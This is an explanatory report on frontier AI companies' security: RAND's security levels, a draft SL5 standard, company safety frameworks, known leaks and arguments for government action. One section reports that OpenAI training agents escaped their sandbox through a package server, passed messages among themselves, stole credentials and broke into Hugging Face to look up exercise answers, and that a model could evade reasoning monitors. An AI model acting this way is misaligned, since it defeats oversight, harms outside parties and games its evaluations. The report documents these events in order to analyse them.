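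Physical isolation starts with locked doors and regular searches for intruders and hidden devices. At SL4 the company bans phones near the protected machines and removes or blocks parts such as wireless antennas and USB ports. It also has to consider the faint electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, which can reveal what the equipment is processing. At SL5 the weights used for training and research stay on a network with no outside connection, and staff can take out at most 50 gigabytes a month in total. For a 2-terabyte model this is more than the SL4 limit, but several people have to review and approve each transfer.

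### Outside attack exercises

A company hires people to attack its defenses because it can't tell from a checklist whether they work. At SL2, an accredited outside firm tests the system, and the company pays members of the public who report flaws. At SL3, the attackers are an elite outside team with a large budget. The company gives them its system designs, code and an employee's login details so they can imitate an insider or an intruder who has already studied the company. The team tests each independent layer separately, and the whole system fails the test if any layer fails.

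At SL4 the outside team also needs experience with foreign intelligence services. Testers start inside the protected area and look for ways to get data out, while automated software keeps trying to copy itself to the internet. The software also tests whether an AI model could escape, since the model would need the same kind of route. The company's own security team should also include people who can find previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

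### Why know-how is harder to protect

The output limit that delays a thief for 2,000 days does nothing to protect algorithmic insights. Ten pages of notes on a new training method take up about 30 kilobytes as plain text. At a steady 1 gigabyte a day, a thief could copy them out in about three seconds, and an employee who remembered them would not need to transfer any files.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the 2024 framework to this problem for RAND. They drew on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in May 2025. They list 44 types of attack, six of them new, in the same nine categories. The new types mostly exploit the fact that people can see, hear or talk about an idea, for example by watching a screen, hiring a former employee or steering a casual conversation. The experts were most worried about attacks through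 people. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed login details or former employees, because such attacks depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

Stolen methods can be worth more than a stolen model. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. Someone who steals a model's weights can use that model immediately, but stolen methods can improve every model the thief trains later, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say which ideas companies should keep secret, and they point out that some may do more good if everyone can use them.

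The five levels for protecting insights build on those for protecting model weights. The main defense is compartmentalization, which limits each person to the information their job requires.

| Insight level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1 | A few measures beyond those for weights, such as better detection of intruders on important computers |
| 2 | Sensitive research shared only with the teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
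| 3 | Formal secrecy labels and compartments, no personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual behavior |
| 4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, remote work only from approved locations, strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of publications |
| 5 | Nobody in more than one of the most secret compartments, no remote work on protected ideas, government-style clearances, living quarters on site |

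AI tools can undermine this system. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's files might reveal a secret method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. Companies at level 4 would therefore stop using AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. Any assistants they ran themselves would still need to be restricted by the compartments.

A company can choose different security levels for its model weights and its research methods. If it expects foreign spies to target its weights, it might aim for SL4 for the weights and accept SL2 for the methods. This would be cheaper than SL4 for both, but a capable state could still steal the methods and train a similar model.

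### The draft standard for SL5

The most detailed attempt to work out what SL5 would require in practice is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. The draft is dated March 2026 and appeared as a preprint in May. Contributors included OpenAI's security chief, a deputy security chief at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, although, according to the draft, being listed as a contributor doesn't mean endorsing all of it.

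The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft is mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing all of its own AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. It argues that at that point a model will be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for sales to customers. Rivals would then have strong reasons to steal or sabotage it, so the draft covers damage to models and research as well as theft.

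In this design, the company develops, trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, smaller areas called "weight enclaves" hold the model weights and run only tested and approved code. Each enclave has a physical limit on how much data can leave it. To send out less data, a company could remove the model's written reasoning and send only the final answer. AI-designed experiments would run elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined machines without direct access to the weights.

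The draft covers only requirements that take years to prepare:

- **Buildings.** Anyone working on the isolated network would have to be in a building that follows the intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. These rules cover walls, doors, alarms and shielding against electromagnetic emissions. Weight enclaves would also need shielded equipment racks that weaken escaping signals ten billion times. It is much easier to include these features during construction than to add them to a finished data center.
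- **Chips.** Chips would have to protect their own memory, check the code they run and encrypt the data they exchange. Chipmakers have to include these features before they finalize a design, so AI companies need to ask for them years ahead. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely partly on the computer's main processor for such protection.
- **Staff.** The company would assign every job to one of five sensitivity levels and build its own system for vetting and monitoring. People at the top level would go through interviews and a new check every 13 months. Only they could enter the protected areas without an escort, and always at least in pairs.
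- **Suppliers and incoming data.** The company would inspect equipment for tampering and screen all outside data before moving it onto the isolated network. An attacker could hide instructions or misleading examples in the data to corrupt a model. Nobody has a reliable way to detect this, so the authors also want companies to pay for research on it.

These lead times are the authors' main reason for starting now. A company could tighten its login rules in a week, but in 2028 it couldn't quickly get a shielded building or a chip with features that nobody had designed. The authors don't say how long each step would take, so the draft doesn't show whether starting in 2027 would be too late.

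### What companies would have to give up

The requirements would end several practices that make AI research fast and convenient. Engineers could not test unfinished code interactively on systems that hold the weights. Staff could not reach the isolated network from home, use wireless devices in the protected areas or hold video calls there. Researchers could not install new software or load a dataset directly from the internet, and outside technicians could not repair the machines without an escort.

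Each enclave must fit inside one facility and can't connect directly to another enclave over a network. A company that trains a model across several data centers would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make such training impossible. One idea they call speculative is to combine the sites' results once a day by moving drives between them.

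Companies would also have to change how they sell access to their most sensitive models. The isolated network has no connection to the public internet, so customers could not use a model that existed only there. A company could sell a less capable model from an ordinary data center, but it would lose income from its best model. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the task force, listed as an open question whether companies could keep serving models at SL5 at all.

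In the same talk she explained why companies can't just copy the government's methods. Security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and many of the technical staff are not US citizens. Strict compartments would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and few engineers would agree to move to a remote data center. The draft addresses the last problem by letting offices in cities such as San Francisco join the isolated network through encrypted links if they meet the same building rules. But the draft says it is uncertain whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states.

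The authors are also unsure how well a private company could vet its own staff. It can't see everything that government investigators can, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can watch employees. The company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and the authors question how much that would assure outsiders. They conclude that companies may need government help with vetting, through classified contracts or new laws.

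### What the higher levels would cost

None of the reports estimates the cost of SL4 or SL5. The closest is RAND's staffing guidance, which suggests that an SL3 security team have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the workforce, whichever is larger. A company with 5,000 employees would need 250. If each cost $600,000 a year in pay and overhead, the team would cost $150 million a year, before any spending on buildings, chips or testing. The suggested minimum at SL4 is about 100 people, which a company of that size would already exceed by following the SL3 guidance.

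Lost research time could cost more than the security team, but nobody has measured it. The estimates in these reports are judgments by experts, who disagreed most about measures that would slow research or make collaboration harder. In the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and would be expensive, whichever point they stressed. They disagreed about whether protecting a particular company's secrets was worth the disruption.

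Most participants who had worked in intelligence considered shielded rooms and soundproofing essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the cost. Only one of the 20 participants was listed as an AI researcher, so the study provides little evidence about how much these rules would slow AI research.

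## How secure the leading AI companies are now

None of the leading American AI companies publicly claims to have reached SL4, the level at which a company should be able to stop most operations by foreign intelligence services. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each indicated that they plan mainly for attacks by criminals and other groups without a state's resources. OpenAI and Meta list safeguards but don't say which attackers they are meant to stop.

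All five publish a safety framework, a policy listing the dangerous abilities the company will look for in its models and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation nonprofit METR, compares twelve such policies and lists protection of model weights among their shared components. The companies write these policies themselves and can change them.

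### What each company promises

Anthropic makes the most detailed promise. It sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it released its first model under ASL-3, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. It applied ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The security half of ASL-3 has more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to the model weights and early limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems.

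ASL-3 should stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and most dishonest employees. The spring 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* excluded state programs that specifically target the company, along with about ten non-state groups with state-level backing. The next version, which took effect about a week before the launch of Opus 4, also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Those employees are best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic called the change minor, while critics said the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

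Anthropic loosened the policy again in February 2026. Until then, it had committed to adding stricter protection against misuse and theft if a model crossed a capability threshold. Under the 2025 text, a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would have required protection against theft by states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts most of the hardest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic argues that one company can't reach the top security levels by itself, citing RAND's finding that SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. That is a fair reading of RAND, but the change leaves Anthropic with no binding promise to protect against state attackers.

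OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, it had not yet worked out what the Critical safeguards would be, and it said it would halt development of any model that reached Critical until it had. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, criticized the company for not saying which attackers it planned to withstand.

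In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a coming model, GPT-6 Astra, reaching the Critical threshold for hacking ability. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later. By then it had paused some training, encrypted Astra's saved copies and tightened access to them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has two paragraphs on security controls, which mention restrictions on outgoing data and detection aimed at theft of the weights. OpenAI names no attacker or security level there, so an outsider can't tell whether the Critical safeguards would stop a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or neither.

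OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists encryption of unreleased weights in storage and in transit, approval by several people, staff screening and outside audits. It also says that OpenAI runs models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, with outgoing connections restricted by default. That same month, OpenAI's agents were already getting around those restrictions. In September, OpenAI announced encryption for Astra, which suggests either that the earlier encryption did not cover every internal copy or that OpenAI no longer thought it strong enough.

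Google DeepMind is the only one of the five that ties its promise to RAND's scale. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, raises the standard for models that could help with serious misuse to "Security Level 2+". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, describes this as RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. This is an improvement but still below SL3, and the analysis criticizes the framework for relying on Google's own judgment with little outside accountability. The 2025 versions had recommended SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that can automate it. Google also warned that whether it adopted such measures might depend on other developers doing the same.

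xAI missed its own deadline. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated 20 February, it promised an updated version within three months, and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) came out after six. There the company stated that its security was already good enough to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, also from AI Lab Watch, singled out this claim for criticism, and xAI offered no evidence that would let a reader test it. The company replaced the document with xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June.

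Meta's security is harder to judge because the company gives some of its models away. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect the most dangerous models from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves the decision to Meta. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has since replaced that text and covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. In July 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rated a new model as high risk before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. A month later the company promised to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). A rating that depends on safeguards running on Meta's servers would not hold for a downloaded copy, which runs without them.

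| Developer | Stated protection | What triggers it | Attackers left out | Promises weakened or delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3, against most non-state attackers | Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Targeted state operations, insiders with access to weight systems | More insiders excluded in May 2025, if-then commitments loosened in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | A list of controls | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | Not stated | Critical safeguards undefined in 2025, no security level given in 2026 |
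| Google DeepMind | RAND SL2 plus extra measures | Ability to help with serious misuse | States, by implication | Standard raised in April 2026 |
| Meta | Protection where "feasible" and "practicable" (2025) | The highest risk ratings | Not stated | Plans to publish some weights |
| xAI | Protection against non-state attackers (2025) | None, described as already in place | States, by implication | Framework three months late |

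### What outsiders can check

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel of reviewers grades AI companies, is the best-known outside assessment. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led five of the six domains, while OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

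The index provides little evidence about whether anyone could steal a model. Its reviewers have relied mainly on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, and none of the six domains in earlier editions was security. A company that explains its policies well will score better than one that has stronger defenses but discloses nothing. METR's comparison has the same limit because it covers what the companies have written rather than what they do.

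OpenAI says it has ISO 27001 certification, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II reports, for which an auditor checks over several months that a company follows its own controls. Thousands of ordinary software companies have both. These audits would catch a company that never reviewed who had access to its systems, but they are not designed to test whether a foreign intelligence service could break in.

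*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives one of the few public estimates of AI companies' security on RAND's scale. Its fictional leading company, which represents the real ones, had reached SL2 and was working towards SL3. The AI Futures Project had no inside access to any company's defenses, and some companies have added controls since. But the estimate is close to what Google and Anthropic say about their own security, which they have little reason to understate.

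Outside investigators got a much closer look at OpenAI's systems after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's reconstruction of events, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the models' behavior. OpenAI (2026) announced this work in July. On 26 August it published its own technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs separately. However, the investigators were examining one incident, and their brief did not cover whether a thief could reach the weights.

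### Leaks, theft and copying

Both known leaks of complete weights from prominent developers happened after the company had given the files to outsiders, and neither involved a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of one of Mistral's older models, leaked by an employee of an early customer. Leading developers now avoid giving outsiders the files of their best models.

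Know-how has leaked through employees. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages on the company's AI chips and the software that runs them to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, while he was setting up an AI business in China. He pasted material into a notes application and saved it as PDF files, which Google's monitoring did not catch at the time. Federal prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, and accused him of taking confidential material before he was due to join OpenAI. The civil suit did not allege that a foreign government was involved.

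Hackers have also reached company systems. In early 2023 an intruder took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum where staff discussed their work. The company told its employees and board that April but not the public or the FBI, and the breach became public when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. According to that report, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that attackers had taken names and email addresses of some of its business customers from Mixpanel, an analytics software supplier.

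Anthropic's known losses in 2026 came from mistakes. In March it left drafts about its unreleased Mythos model in a publicly readable data store, and days later it accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code, in a software update. In April it investigated a report that outsiders had used Mythos through a contractor's systems. None of these cases exposed model weights, but Anthropic's security policy, the most detailed in the industry, did not prevent ordinary errors.

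Distillation is the only form of copying for which the companies have published large numbers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts. On 30 September OpenAI published a post about disrupting a "coordinated model-distillation campaign". In November it reported a rise in attempted misuse, including by groups that want to distill its models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

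These accusations come from the companies themselves, and Ars Technica reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both lobbied the government for help against distillation. The copying is plausible, but outsiders can't say how much it improved the Chinese models.

### When the companies' own agents broke out

In the most serious known security failures of 2026, which had no human attacker, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into other companies' systems. The model weights stayed on OpenAI's servers. Containing agents and protecting weights from spies are separate problems, and a company could solve one without solving the other.

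OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. OpenAI had blocked internet access for many of the agents, but let them install software through Artifactory, a package server that was connected to the internet. On 12 May, agents began leaving each other messages on the server. On 26 May, one of them made the server fetch a page from the internet, and a month later agents gained administrator rights over the server.

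OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server. Its security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the machine, which also erased the messages. Another team had noticed messages and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the people leading the response didn't know how significant these findings were. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were online again and had a new message board.

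The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, of which OpenAI's models had never solved 198. Almost all the exercises the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents looked for the answers elsewhere. On 9 July one took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service. On 10 July another found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet. Over the next two days agents used two previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and collected passwords and keys from machines in four regions.

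Hugging Face lost some private data and credentials, and agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's security team tried using an AI lab's model to help, but the model's restrictions on hacking got in the way, so the team used an open-weight model from Z.ai instead. OpenAI says the episode did not affect its own customers' data.

The agents also attacked OpenAI. On 13 July they stole a signing key and forged administrator credentials, and by 19 July they controlled a research cluster and could read secrets for its cloud systems. An alert about unusual activity went off that day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that in a separate run, a model from the same family as Astra found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create another administrator account. OpenAI's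 statement that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident may be accurate, but a related model took part in the wider failure.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic for the next incident, because the company improved the monitor using the behavior that the investigation had found. The monitor also depends partly on reading the model's written reasoning. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

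To make the repairs, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use. This is one of the few published figures for the burden of tighter control on a frontier developer, though it covers containment and not protection against theft.

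On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was training got limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS service, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of OpenAI's November disclosure by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company has since built a system that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that frontier training should have no live internet access, and describes teams of its strongest models that keep trying to break out.

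OpenAI has disclosed far more about these failures than its rivals have about theirs, so the failures are weak evidence that OpenAI is worse than the others. The British institute's tests went wrong in a similar way with an Anthropic model.

The break-ins give some evidence of how long a thief could go unnoticed. The agents started inside OpenAI's network, which an outside thief would first have to enter. They kept administrator rights over a shared server for more than a week until it crashed, and later used forged credentials for six days before an alert. A careful human spy would have drawn less attention. However, OpenAI has not said whether the systems the agents controlled offered any route to the weights.

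### How far the companies are from stopping a state

By their own descriptions, the companies that say what kind of attacker they defend against are between SL2 and SL3. That is one to two levels short of SL4 and two to three short of SL5, which takes years to prepare for.

AI may be widening the gap between attackers' abilities and the companies' defenses. On RAND's 2024 scale, mainly states and a few rich groups have a supply of unknown software flaws. In November 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber, a hacking model for vetted customers, had helped to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Defenders can use such models too, and OpenAI is sending its findings to the kernel's maintainers. But an attacker with similar tools might no longer need a state's resources to find such flaws.

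A determined intelligence service could very likely steal weights from at least some of these companies. RAND's experts, the companies' own exclusions and the slow detection at OpenAI all support this conclusion. Much less is clear about any single company. Anthropic, for example, could have raised its security well above its published minimum since 2025 without announcing it.

No state is confirmed to have stolen a leading American company's weights, but this is only mildly reassuring. A thief copies the weights and leaves the original files in place, companies have kept quiet about breaches, and a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to use it in secret.

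The leading AI companies do not publish the facts that would show how secure they are, including how many copies of their model weights exist, how many people can read them, how much data can leave each site in a day, and what happened in the last test where an outside team tried to steal something. Publishing some of these facts would help an attacker, but a company could safely publish the date of its last such test, the level of attacker the testers imitated, and whether they got the weights out.

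## The case for government action on AI company security

AI companies already have good reasons to protect their models, which cost billions of dollars to develop. Supporters of government action argue that these reasons aren't enough, because a theft would hurt many people besides the company and some of the best defenses need powers only a government has.

### Who would bear the cost of a theft

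A stolen model runs without its developer's controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a stolen model to an open-weight one, except that it may have none of the precautions taken before an open release. A company that plans to publish a model can first remove dangerous material from the training data, whereas a company that plans to keep the weights private may rely on filters that run on its own servers.

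A theft could also erase the lead of American models over Chinese ones, which is probably less than a year. A state that stole the best American model and had the chips to run it could catch up almost at once. The gap would reopen as American companies trained new models, unless the thief kept stealing or also took the training methods. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, argues that each month without a theft is a month to build safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. If so, the benefit of preventing theft depends heavily on how the country uses that time.

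A company bears only part of the losses from a security breach. Economists call the rest an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models this for companies that deploy AI agents. A breach happens with probability p, costs the company L, and costs society as a whole (1 + e) × L, where e is the harm to outsiders as a multiple of the company's own loss. The company weighs its own expected loss, p × L, while society should weigh the full expected loss, (1 + e) × p × L.

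The paper is about damage that spreads from a hacked agent to customers and infrastructure, but the same arithmetic applies to stolen weights. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $10 billion and everyone else $40 billion, so e is 4. A security measure that lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point is then worth $100 million a year to the company and $500 million to society. If the measure costs $300 million a year, the company will turn it down even though society would gain.

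Those figures are invented, and any estimate of e for a real frontier developer is a guess. It is probably highest for theft by a foreign intelligence service, which might use the model in secret with little effect on the developer's sales. It is lower for theft by a criminal who sells cheap access to the model, because the developer would lose customers. The argument for government action is therefore much stronger for protection against states than against ordinary criminals.

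Each company's security also affects the others. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal showed in 2003 that one party's weak protection can raise its neighbors' risk, so parties who decide separately spend too little on protection overall, as *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) explains. A state that wants a frontier model needs to steal it from only one company. If five companies have similar models and each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. If one company eliminated its risk, the figure would fall only to 34 percent. If all five cut their risk to 2 percent, it would fall to about 10 percent.

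One company's security effort may bring even less benefit because thieves can move on to an easier target. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this point and adds that insurers, who might have pushed all their clients to improve together, have so far struggled to solve such coordination problems. Competition makes the problem worse, since a company that slows its research to secure it may lose ground to one that doesn't. These problems are a stronger argument for a common minimum security standard for every frontier developer than for helping whichever company asks first.

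### Whether companies could reach SL5 alone

In *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), an agenda for the whole field, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues make the fullest case that AI companies need government help. They estimate that companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money. They estimate that SL5, the level meant to withstand the best-funded state operations, would take at least five years and require active support from national security agencies.

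If that is right, the government's reasons to act depend on the security level. A company that stays below SL4 lacks the will or the incentive to reach it, and a rule or a payment could change that. A company that tries for SL5 also lacks some of the means to reach it.

The paper's five-year timetable has less support than its list of priorities. More than 20 experts helped choose the priorities. 14 of them scored the options at a workshop, while seven others rated how hard each would be. Individual authors then wrote the chapters from their own knowledge, so the five-year figure is the judgment of a few people. Three of the main authors work for Irregular, which sells attack exercises and security assessments to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from several recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

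Nobody in this debate has shown that a company could reach SL5 entirely on its own. Thiergart and colleagues come closest in their draft standard, which aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, at least two years earlier than the agenda's estimate implies. Three people who co-wrote the agenda also contributed to the draft, so the two documents don't represent opposing sides.

The draft undermines the claim in Gekker and colleagues' agenda that only the government can provide isolated facilities at secure locations. Under the draft, a company would build and certify such facilities itself, which would be expensive but would not require special powers.

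The agenda makes a stronger case on personnel, since Thiergart and colleagues are themselves unsure whether private vetting would be enough. A company can interview an applicant's references, but it can't check the applicant's name against US intelligence on people recruited by foreign spy services. Lying on a government clearance form can also be a crime, while someone who lies to an employer usually risks only losing the job.

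A company that built everything in the draft would still struggle to find out whether it worked. Testing SL5 would require attackers as skilled as those of the strongest states, and in the United States such people mostly work for the government. Private companies also can't punish a foreign state. Gekker and colleagues want the United States to declare how it would respond to the theft of model weights, for example with sanctions, and say that no office currently has the job of writing such a policy. The government usually works out who was behind a major cyberattack but finds it harder to prove this in public, so a threat of punishment would not always be convincing.

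Companies could probably build most of SL5 themselves, but they would need the government for intelligence about spies, the most thorough vetting and a realistic test.

### What the government could do, and who would pay

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, asks the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the institute and the intelligence agencies to help leading developers protect their work against hackers and insiders. It also calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centers used for military and intelligence work. The plan places no duty on companies. The order that Trump signed in June 2026 takes the same approach and rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening lines (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

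| Instrument | Who would mainly pay | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Companies that adopt them | Congress has told the NSA to write guidance |
| Threat intelligence and attack exercises | Government | Voluntary cooperation |
| Staff vetting | Government for investigations, companies for delays | Formal clearances tied to classified work |
| Conditions in federal contracts | Companies, then the Pentagon through higher prices | Congress has told the Pentagon to write them |
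| Legal minimums | Companies | Three states require published plans |
| Subsidy or tax relief | Taxpayers | Proposed |
| Secure government sites | Taxpayers, perhaps with rent from companies | Early partnerships, mainly for science |

#### Voluntary standards

Voluntary standards cost the government the least and are the easiest to pass. Section 6601 of the defense policy act for FY2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to publish guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states. The section covers weaknesses in AI systems and their suppliers, and ways to detect and recover from attacks (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*, 2025). It sets no deadline, and companies may ignore the guidance.

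An earlier bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, went further than Section 6601, which has no contingency plan for government-controlled AI development. According to congress.wiki (2025), the earlier bill would have had the NSA prepare such a plan for building highly secure AI systems, and consider when security needs might require heavy government involvement.

Guidance mainly helps companies that want to improve their security but don't know how. It does little for companies that have decided the improvements aren't worth the cost, which is the problem the underinvestment argument describes.

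#### Threat intelligence and attack exercises

Government agencies know things about attackers that companies can't find out. Gekker and colleagues propose regular briefings on foreign operations against AI companies, and exercises in which government hackers attack a company's defenses and report what they find. They also want a dedicated center where companies share details of incidents and near misses, as banks, hospitals and energy companies already do. Members of such centers usually pay fees, so the center could cost taxpayers little. Companies would want legal protection first, because sharing information with rivals can raise antitrust problems and reporting an incident can lead to a lawsuit.

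The exercises would cost the government more, but not a great deal. If ten government specialists worked full time on each of five companies, at the $351,000 per person that the Institute for Progress assumed for the AI Safety Institute's staff, the total would be about $18 million a year. Secrecy is a harder problem than cost. An agency that uses its best tools in an exercise risks revealing them to the company's staff, including any spies, but an exercise without those tools won't imitate an attack by a leading state.

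#### Staff vetting

An agency can brief a company on classified threats only if somebody there has a clearance. Gekker and colleagues describe two ways to extend government vetting to AI companies. The government could give formal clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, or run selected parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance.

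The cheaper option looks more practical. If each of five companies followed RAND's suggestion and let no more than 100 people use the machines that hold its weights, the government would have about 500 people to check. Even at $10,000 each, the checks would cost $5 million. Companies would bear the larger burden, because they would lose time waiting for results and might have to move staff whom the government turned down. The experts who advised Gekker and colleagues ranked vetting tenth among their cost-effective priorities. They ranked specifications for attack exercises second, but Irregular sells that work.

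#### Conditions in federal contracts

The federal government's strongest existing tool is Section 1513 of the same defense act, which orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to make contractors follow it. The section (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025) covers a model's weights, source code and training methods as well as the finished product. The strictest tier must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which are the government's most sensitive networks. The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against the downsides of slowing AI development.

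Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build on its certification program for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). In *CMMC For AI?*, a law firm's analysis, Ferraro (2026) expects the rules to affect AI security well beyond defense, and perhaps to become the industry's de facto standard, because the Pentagon buys so much. Contractors would probably pass much of the cost of complying on to the Pentagon through higher prices.

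The law has three weaknesses. It sets no deadline for the framework, and required only a progress update within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. It covers systems the Pentagon acquires and the components used to develop them, so a company's strongest unreleased model could fall outside it unless that model shares code or methods with an acquired system. It also doesn't apply to companies that don't sell to the Pentagon, such as Anthropic, which the Pentagon has effectively blacklisted over a dispute about how the military may use its models. That dispute is unrelated to how well Anthropic protects them.

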